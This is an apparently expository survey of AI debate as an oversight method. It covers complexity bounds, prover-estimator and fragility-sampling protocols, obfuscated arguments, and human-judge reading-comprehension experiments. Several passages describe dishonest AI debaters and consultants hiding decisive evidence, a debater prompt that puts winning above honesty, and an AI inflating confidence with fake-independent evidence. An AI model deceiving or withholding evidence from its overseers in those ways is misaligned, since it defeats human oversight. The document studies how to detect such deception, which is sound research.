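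*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of how hard the problem is. This is too optimistic, because the number depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that judge needs n² gates for an input of n bits, the new one reads 43 bits for the same million-bit input. The paper is right that 43 bits is still tiny compared with the debate, and that each check is very simple.

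### Why the judge can't read much less

If f depends on every bit of x, the judge must read more than log n bits. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits can look at only 2^ℓ − 1 different places. If a bit of x isn't among them, changing that bit can't change the verdict, although it sometimes changes the right answer. For example, to decide whether a string of 2²⁰ bits has an odd number of 1s, the judge has to read at least 21 bits. Reading 23 is enough, because a circuit for this question needs 2²⁰ − 1 gates if gates can test whether two bits differ. Choosing what to read at random helps little, because a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

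Nobody seems to know how far above log n DQC(f) can go when f is a function that computers can calculate quickly. *Debate is efficient with your time* links this to an old problem about circuit size. If someone proved that DQC(f) ≥ log n + 6 for such a function, the upper bound of log m + 3 would imply that every circuit for f has at least 8n gates. This would have been a breakthrough in February 2026. The best lower bounds for specific functions were then about 5n gates, or 3.1n if a circuit may use any type of two-input gate, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026).

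OpenAI has since posted, on 24 November, a proof by an unreleased model that any circuit for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster in size than the list does in length. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed this result inside a paper on matrix multiplication. To give a new record lower bound on circuit size, a lower bound on DQC would now have to exceed log n by an amount that grows with n. The new result doesn't show that judges have to read more, because a function may need large circuits and still have a debate with a simple judge.

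### Bits, rulings and the work of finding a mistake

Reading 23 bits is different from making 23 human judgements. The judge in this model looks up two values and applies a rule such as "and". Deciding whether two clauses contradict each other may take a lawyer an hour, and the query count doesn't include that time. The cross-examination lemma also requires Alice to write out the judge's computation step by step, which she can't do when the judge is a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists human judgement as an open problem, along with language-model judges whose workings the debaters can't use.

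The paper also leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. This limit hardly matters for a circuit of a million gates, since Bob can evaluate the whole circuit and see where Alice went wrong. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, Bob may have to do an exponential amount of work to find the right message. In an obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps, Bob could name the false step in ten bits, but he doesn't know which step is false.

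Doubly-efficient debate avoids this difficulty only when Bob can check every step. Li and colleagues consider applying it to a claim that Alice splits into q sub-claims, each of which she splits again, down to depth d. The judge would need to make only one ruling, but the debaters would have to do work proportional to qᵈ, an amount of work they call "infeasible in most cases". With 100 sub-claims at each split and five levels of splitting, the bottom level would have ten billion claims.

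## Judging a claim by sampling its parts

Bob doesn't have to check all ten billion claims if the conclusion can be wrong only when a large share of them are wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, a few random checks will probably find a false claim. Barnes and Christiano made this point about arguments that fail only if 200 of their 1,000 steps are false. In two later protocols that develop the idea, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob can do well against a false claim without knowing which sub-claim is false.

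Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the first protocol, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Both papers are theoretical and don't test their protocols on language models.

### Bob estimates and Alice looks for his mistake

In earlier forms of debate, Bob has to say which of Alice's sub-claims is false. He loses to an obfuscated argument because he doesn't know which one is false. In prover-estimator debate, Bob (the estimator) only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice (the prover) has to find a mistake in his estimates.

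Everyone agrees in advance on a rule that turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are". Alice starts by calling the original claim true or false, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. Each round then goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
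3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out in step 4.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false. The rule turns these results into an answer for the claim, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.
5. If Alice said "too low", she scores this answer minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse, and "about right" scores nothing. Bob scores the opposite of whatever she scores.
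6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, the judge rules on the current claim, and the ruling replaces the random draw. A whole debate therefore takes one human ruling.

Step 5 tests whether Bob is consistent. If he calls a claim 30 per cent likely, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 80 per cent, Alice gains half a point on average by saying "too low".

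Later scores count for more. In a debate with d rounds of splitting, the judge's ruling has a weight of 1, the consistency check just before it has a weight of 1/ρ, the one before that 1/ρ², and so on, where ρ is greater than 1. Alice also gets an opening bonus of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

### What an honest Alice can earn

The number ρ limits how fragile Alice's argument can be. A breakdown is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the claim's probability by at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. This resembles the stability condition in doubly-efficient debate, but it applies to each breakdown separately.

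Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 of them do. Bob has to make at least 17 of those 66 come out as not supporting the claim in each of his random draws for the majority to fail every time. His error on each of the 66 papers must then average about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. The table shows what an honest Alice earns if she splits the claim once and the judge then rules on one paper.

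| Bob's strategy | Opening bonus | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth throughout | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| He calls the claim false but tells the truth about the papers | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| He calls the claim false and shades the papers to match | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the last row, Bob must give at least one of the 66 papers a probability of 74 per cent or less. Alice picks that paper and says "too low", and the judge finds that the paper supports the claim.

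Bob loses more by lying than he gains, however many rounds there are. If he is wrong about a claim, he must either be inconsistent or be wrong about some sub-claim by at least 1/ρ as much. The next score counts ρ times as much, which makes up for the smaller error, so he can't reduce his loss by spreading the lie over more rounds. An honest Alice who has a ρ-stable breakdown and can answer every sub-claim in it therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.

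### Why hiding the flaw stops paying

Now suppose the claim is false, and Alice defends it with 100 steps that must all hold. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and the first step a probability of 99/100. If the first step is drawn as true, he gives the second 98/99, and so on. Every draw of the 100 steps then has exactly one false step, in a random place. Bob's probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the check.

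She then has to pick a step and say which way Bob is wrong about it. His overall probability for any step is 99 per cent. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't beat an opponent who admits that he doesn't know.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing code that puts everything into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the code has bugs without being able to find one, and that confidence is enough in this protocol.

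Alice may have partial knowledge that makes her harder to beat than in this example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any given Alice, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If a test that draws on Alice's abilities can distinguish his estimates from the true answers, they adjust the estimates to defeat that test, then look for another. They show that the number of corrections is limited, which also limits how much more computing power Bob needs than Alice.

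The limit grows exponentially with q, because Bob keeps a probability for every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 papers have more than 10²⁹. The theorem therefore covers only breakdowns into a small, fixed number of parts.

Nobody could carry out the corrections, since each one requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that constructing him probably takes exponential time in general, and lists finding a proof or a counterexample among its open problems.

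Bob can also use these estimates dishonestly. If all 100 steps are true, he can pretend that exactly one is false. Alice then earns 0.01, because his estimate for each step is off by only 0.01. A stable argument would have guaranteed her 0.06, and she would earn almost as much by lying. The protocol therefore stays sound for long chains but loses completeness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety.

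### A leader, a follower and an average

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other, the follower, plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given that response. Alice leads here because the proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed.

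If Alice is honest, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question. If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, the strongest Bob can hold her average to about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1). In the example with 99 papers, lying on a fifth of the questions would lower this limit from 0.0625 to 0.05. In equilibrium, Alice therefore answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

Bob's strategy may fail against a different Alice, and Alice keeps changing during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he has a chance to approach a best response to her current strategy before it changes again.

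The guarantee also holds only on average over a population of questions. Suppose Alice says that each of 1,000 contracts is free of contradictions. Ten of them contain one, but she can't tell which. Bob can give every contract a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and Alice can't exploit his estimates, even though he is badly wrong about those ten. His estimates discourage Alice from lying in general, but the judge can't use them to identify which ten contracts to reject.

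In a reply to a commenter, Irving added the condition that Bob has to know what Alice knows. The theory assumes that both can draw on the same abilities, as two copies of one model could. If Alice were much stronger, she might recognize errors in Bob's estimates that he can't see, and could then navigate an argument that looks obfuscated to him.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues remove the probability estimates and have Bob examine the structure of Alice's argument. Alice first answers the original question. Each round then has three steps.

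1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer for the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

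After d rounds, the judge rules on the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the ruling agrees with her answer.

The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity. Let z be Alice's list of answers, and let f(z) be the answer that the rule gives for the claim. A sensitive block is a set of answers in z that would change f(z) if we reversed all of them. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is then the solution of this problem:

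maximize the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

where each w_B ≥ 0 and, for every sub-claim i, the blocks that contain i have a total weight of at most 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are linear. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here, the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

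where each tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, the sub-claims in B have a total weight of at least 1.

Both problems have the same optimal value. Bob also uses the dual weights to sample the sub-claims, picking sub-claim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose a drug is worth taking if it is safe and at least two of three trials found that it works. Alice says the drug is safe and all three trials found that it works. Her conclusion that the drug is worth taking would change if she were wrong about its safety or about any two of the trials.

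| Sub-claim | Weight | Chance that Bob picks it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 1 | 40% |
| Trial 1 found that it works | 1/2 | 20% |
| Trial 2 found that it works | 1/2 | 20% |
| Trial 3 found that it works | 1/2 | 20% |

The weights add up to 2.5. No smaller total is possible, because the block "safe" with weight 1 and the three pairs of trials with weight 1/2 each also add up to 2.5. If the drug isn't worth taking, then either it is unsafe or at least two trials failed. Either way, Bob picks a false sub-claim at least 40 per cent of the time. If he picked each of the four sub-claims with equal probability, he would catch a lie about safety only 25 per cent of the time.

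The measure is older than its use in debate. According to Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, two groups introduced it independently in 2013 and showed that it equals an earlier measure, up to a constant factor. The earlier measure is the average number of entries a randomized checker has to look up to confirm a list of answers. When given a list that leads to a different result, the checker must notice at least half of the time. So the measure of an argument's fragility also measures how much spot-checking the argument needs.

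Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ-stability is equivalent to having fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ. To overturn a true conclusion while being wrong by at most ε about each sub-claim, Bob has to spread probability over the sensitive blocks. The most probability he can put on the false conclusion is ε times the optimal value of the linear program that defines fractional block sensitivity.

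### Why Bob catches a false claim

If Alice gives a wrong answer to the original question, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d, whatever strategy she uses. Li and colleagues prove this by following the debate down one level at a time.

1. Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and that she has passed both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly. If we reversed her answers in B, all q answers would be correct, and the rule would give the correct answer to the claim. That differs from her answer, so B is a sensitive block.
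2. The sub-claims in B therefore have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. So Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
3. If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. She is still defending a wrong answer after d rounds with probability at least (1/ρ)^d = ρ^−d. The judge then rules against her.

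If Alice fails one of the checks along the way, she loses sooner, which only raises the probability.

An honest Alice never loses if she knows a breakdown that stays within the limit and can answer every sub-claim in it. In repeated debates, the judge can therefore reject her answer the first time she loses.

The proof assumes that the agreed rule gives the right answer whenever all the answers to the sub-claims are right. People have to be able to confirm this for each breakdown Alice proposes. If she says a law will reduce crime because crime fell in most of ten cities that passed it, the judge must still decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, which sampling the cities doesn't help with.

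### Sixty-six papers and fifty papers

Li and colleagues use the example of a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Readers would accept the assumption if most of the published literature supported it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support it. If most of the 99 actually don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with proportions instead of whole papers and get exactly 4. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie.

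If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she loses her majority if even one of the 50 does not. Each of them therefore needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an argument that depends on every piece of evidence deserves suspicion if people have to make a fuzzy judgement about each piece.

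Now suppose that Alice has to break each sub-claim into 99 smaller ones, and each of those into another 99. At depth 3, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64 in each debate, so over 293 debates he has at least a 99 per cent chance of catching it. This takes 293 human rulings, whereas checking every bottom claim would take nearly a million. Alice writes out only 297 sub-claims per debate, because she expands only the ones that Bob picks.

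These numbers are for a judge who never rejects a true sub-claim by mistake. If the judge made that mistake once in 1,000 rulings, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 293 debates about a quarter of the time. The judge could allow an occasional loss, but would then need more debates to be equally sure of catching a liar.

### What improved since the first protocol

The newer protocol has a worst-case guarantee. If Alice is wrong about one contract, repeated debates about that contract will almost certainly reveal the error, however well she does on the other 999. In prover-estimator debate, the same contract could be one of the few on which Bob's estimates are wrong.

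Li and colleagues also say that honestly following the protocol is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The same sampling works for Bob against every Alice, even one far more capable than he is. But if Bob knew which sub-claim was false, he would do better to pick it than to sample, so ρ^−d is the least he can achieve.

Bob only solves a linear program and draws a random number, which ordinary software could do. He doesn't need an opinion on whether any sub-claim is true. He does much less than an opponent does in the original proposal, which makes the protocol similar to the single-AI proofs of Chen and colleagues, in which the judge checks a random sample of human answers. According to Li and colleagues, the robustness those proofs require is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight.

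The linear program could be hard to solve in practice. Majority votes are easy because all the supporting papers play the same role, but a complicated rule with 99 sub-claims could have an astronomical number of sensitive blocks. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a fairly simple rule at the start.

They expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without a learner being able to find it. They study debaters who have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. In some of their examples, adversarial debaters never learn to give correct answers, although cooperative ones would after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also cause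 a disproportionate number of wrong answers. For any number m greater than 1, there are cases in which k wrong verdicts cause at least roughly m × k wrong answers.

### The limit for black-box judgement

No protocol can do much better as long as human judgement remains a black box. Suppose that every split in Alice's argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Li and colleagues prove that a checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the human-judgement oracle to be right with probability 1 − ε, even if the checker can see the entire argument from the start. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 90 per cent reliability, that is 52 answers.

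However the checker divides its questions among the sub-claims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of them. If a block is picked at random, in proportion to the optimal weights w_B, its expected share of the questions is at most 1/ρ, so at least one block has a share that small. The same argument applies inside each sub-claim in that block, and at every level below. At the bottom level, some set of answers gets at most ρ^−d of the questions, yet reversing all of those answers would overturn the conclusion. The checker can't tell whether the conclusion is true unless it asks about one of them.

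Doubly-efficient debate takes only one human ruling, but it doesn't break this limit, because Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker. They therefore also count the questions for which Bob predicts what people would say, and in doubly-efficient debate he goes through every step. Their proof also assumes that Alice's statements don't reveal which answers are false. This fits an obfuscated argument, where Alice herself doesn't know which ones are false. They suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

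A proof can need far fewer questions to the oracle if the oracle is not treated as a black box. Chen and colleagues consider an oracle whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a random check will probably expose a false one. A single AI can then prove its result with one question to the oracle, however fragile the computation, provided that a cheating AI has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues can put a database into this form, but nobody knows how to do so for human opinion. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they hope that a weaker assumption about its structure might be enough.

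### Chains in which every step must hold

A proof with 100 steps has a fractional block sensitivity of 100, because one false step is enough to ruin it. Breaking the proof up more gradually doesn't help. If Alice repeatedly splits a 1,024-step proof in half, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but she needs ten rounds to reach a single step, and the sensitivities multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false step is then no better than if he had picked one of the 1,024 at random.

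The claim that a proof is wrong is much easier to defend than the claim that it is right. If Alice says that step 37 fails and all the others hold, her conclusion changes only if she is wrong about step 37, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob will always pick that step. For the same reason, she can easily defend the claim that a contract contains a contradiction if she can point to one, but not the claim that it contains none.

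Many arguments fall between a chain and a vote. In the drug example, safety was an indispensable condition, and it added 1 to a sensitivity of 1.5. Each further indispensable condition adds at least another 1, so a limit of 4 allows very few. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one such condition. For example, an AI might interpret a vague question and then collect plenty of evidence, all of which would be useless if it had misread the question. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that these conditions are known to everyone, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

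Barnes thought that prover-estimator debate did not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that the definition of stability in the paper's first version excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need all their steps. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ in each round, but a long chain still needs about as many debates as it has steps. Barnes also noted that soundness alone had never been difficult to achieve, since a judge could always reject every suspect argument.

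Alice can sometimes avoid a chain by looking for more evidence. If nine separate arguments support a claim, and the claim is true as long as five of them are sound, the sensitivity is only 9/5. But the judge has to know that the arguments are separate. Nine drug trials that used the same faulty instrument may all give the same result whether or not the drug works. UK AISI warns that an AI could make people overconfident by presenting many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol can't check for this.

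They also suggest requiring Alice to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and limiting the debate to claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help with a long proof but not with a long chain of legal or historical reasoning, which nobody can write in Lean.

It is unclear how often an honest debater can find a stable argument for something it knows. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence for that.

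## Human judges of a story they have not read

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran several experiments a little like the one Pfau proposed, but with short stories instead of proofs. These were the first sustained test of how well people judge debates.

The stories come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions. Most of the stories are science fiction and about 5,000 words long. The experimenters looked for questions that people tend to get right if they read the whole story and wrong if they only have time to skim it. Each debate is between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

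### Two studies that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could also search the story in that time.

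Judges who had only the story were right 63 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72 to 74 per cent. Then adding the arguments lowered it to 68 to 72 per cent, so the arguments didn't help and may have done slight harm. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges were also a little more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although right answers didn't have longer arguments than wrong ones.

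The two sides in this study never replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also kept only the better half of their 32 judges, gave them five minutes per verdict and let them abstain. Judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent when they saw the arguments and counter-arguments. When they saw neither, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. The differences weren't statistically significant.

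Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. They suspected that part of the problem was questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where the "wrong" answer is partly defensible.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues kept the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters chose to quote. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software certified as genuine. The judge could comment and ask questions between rounds, and decided when to stop. Judges competed for the highest average score under the rule

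log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50 per cent at the start scores −1. One who continues twice and then gives the right answer 90 per cent scores about −0.25.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They probably could not have exceeded about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had mistaken answers. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

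As an illustration, Michael and colleagues picked a question about a Russian spy called Pashkov who sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted them to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The second answer is right. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favors "any disturbance close to the United States", and after one round the judge was 70 per cent confident in the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99 per cent confident in the right answer.

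Another judge discussed the same question with a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant typed out the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never mentioned where he left it. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were caught with arms, but said it would be hard to build a case on that. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence.

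Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88 per cent of the time in debates and 78 per cent in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time in debates and 54 per cent in consultancies.

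Both teams found signs that better debaters lead to better verdicts, while better consultants lead to worse ones. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 to argue instead of people, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, neither significantly different from the human results. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Khan and colleagues compared 20 versions of their debaters and found that model judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped the honest side more. This is encouraging, but these models had been trained in ways that favor honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive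 models.

### Why the results differ

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw of the story | all of it, for 90 seconds | all of it, for 5 minutes | quotations only | quotations only |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Could the judge ask questions? | no | no | yes | in about half the debates |
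| Comparison | quotations without arguments | quotations without arguments | consultancy | consultancy |
| Accuracy, debate | 68–72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy, comparison | 72–74% | 75% | 74% | 78% |

The accuracies aren't comparable across studies because the researchers selected their questions differently. The useful comparison is between the last two rows of each column.

Michael and colleagues suggest that longer debates helped. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, which may have discouraged lies. But the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained on QuALITY. Letting the judge ask questions doesn't explain the difference either, since debate also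 beat consultancy when judges only read the transcript.

Hiding the story probably mattered more. A judge who can skim the story already answers about two in three questions correctly and may pay little attention to the debaters. Without the story, the judge starts close to guessing, so the debaters have far more to add.

The comparison conditions also measure different things. All four studies gave judges genuine quotations, but in the two by Parrish and colleagues, judges in the comparison condition also saw quotations from both sides, so those studies tested only what the arguments added. In a consultancy, one person chooses all the quotations and may hide the ones that matter. Adding an opponent brings in both the missing evidence and the rebuttals, and the experiments with human judges can't separate the two effects.

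Khan and colleagues tested the effects of arguments and quotations separately with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, more accurate with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. This fits well with the earlier null results. On these questions, debate may help mainly by giving a debater a reason to find the quotation the other side would rather leave out. The arguments around the quotations seem to help the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

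Verifying quotations helps only if the judge takes the verification into account. With their first instructions, the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, so the researchers had to tell them explicitly to trust only verified quotations.

### Reading the transcript or asking questions

Khan and colleagues compared judging a debate after the fact with judging it interactively. In what they call static debate, the judge read the finished transcript of three rounds, gave a probability for each answer and wrote an explanation. In interactive debate, the judge could also comment after the first and second rounds. Each judge did both, on different questions, and every judge got a newly generated debate.

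Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. They also ran a test on a larger set of 400 reading questions, in which GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters and three models, including GPT-4-Turbo, gave the verdicts. Interaction didn't make any of the model judges more accurate, and it lowered accuracy overall.

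One likely reason is that judges don't know what to ask for. In the Pashkov debate, the decisive evidence was an invoice in a stolen car, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't request it. An opponent who has read the story can simply produce it. Questions ought to matter more in a consultancy, where nobody else will bring up the missing evidence. (Even the static consultancies contained questions, which GPT-4-Turbo asked on the human judge's behalf.)

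The finding of equal accuracy is imprecise. Each version had roughly 240 human verdicts, so chance could have hidden a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction. The versions also differed in their instructions, not only in whether the judge asked questions. Interactive debaters received extra advice on winning over the judge, with a reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". If this made the dishonest debaters more effective, it could have offset some of the benefit of asking questions.

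Michael and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in an informal pilot of debates that had no input from the judge and ended when both debaters agreed to stop. Judges were left with basic confusions. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point well enough, so they sometimes argued about it over and over. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. A fixed number of rounds would at least have prevented the early stopping.

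Interactive judges make a similar mistake when they end a debate too early. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates in the main study by Michael and colleagues, the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8 per cent the judge changed sides and stopped at once. A judge who only receives a finished transcript can't do either. For questions like these, judging after the fact seems to reduce accuracy only a little, if the rules make the debate long enough for each side to answer the other. Three rounds may be a little short, since 44 per cent of the judges surveyed by Khan and colleagues would have liked more.

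### What misled the judges

Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and recorded their causes. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts that each cause contributed to. One verdict can have several causes.

| Cause | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used its evidence badly | 46 | 67 | 20 | 13 |
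| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52 | 74 |
| The judge missed or misread something clear | 38 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21 | 26 | – | – |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 29 | 5 | 24 | 3 |

The percentages for Michael and colleagues rest on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so the smaller differences mean little. In both studies, though, judges of debates mostly went wrong because the honest debater failed to show them a decisive passage, and judges of consultancies because a dishonest consultant kept one from them. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. When a consultant shows no evidence against their answer, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

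Both teams conclude that more capable debaters should reduce the errors in debate because an honest debater would find the right passage more often, though the dishonest debater would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters never found the best way to cheat, and that such missed opportunities are hard to spot in transcripts.

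Michael and colleagues had dropped the rule that a debater caught lying must lose, but judges still usually ruled strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led to wrong verdicts. In 8 per cent of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

### How far the judges' confidence could be trusted

A wrong verdict does less harm when the judge is unsure, because a developer can set unsure verdicts aside. Michael and colleagues found that judges' final probabilities were off by an average of 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Debate judges were too cautious when they were less than 90 per cent sure and too confident above that. When they were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

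In consultancies, judges picked the right answer three times in four, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had answered 50 per cent at the start and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall, and overconfidence explains the rest. A judge who always assigned 74 per cent to their preferred answer would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty, while the real judges averaged roughly −1.

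The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were underconfident in debates, perhaps because they had done a calibration exercise beforehand. If a developer kept only the static debates in which the judge was at least 75 per cent sure, 65 per cent of the questions would remain, and the judges' verdicts on them would be 94 per cent accurate. Model judges were overconfident throughout.

Combining the verdicts of about six judges per question, weighted by their confidence, also raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. But each judge had read a different debate about the question, so some of the gain may have come from giving the honest debater several chances to find the right quotation. Having more people read a single transcript might raise accuracy less.

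### An advantage that came from the text

In all these experiments, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story, which the judges could have understood if they had read it too. Michael (2024) explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back on this work, that researchers use access to a hidden story as a stand-in for expertise because repeatable tests with real experts and non-experts are difficult to set up. Michael also notes that the positive result comes from only one domain.

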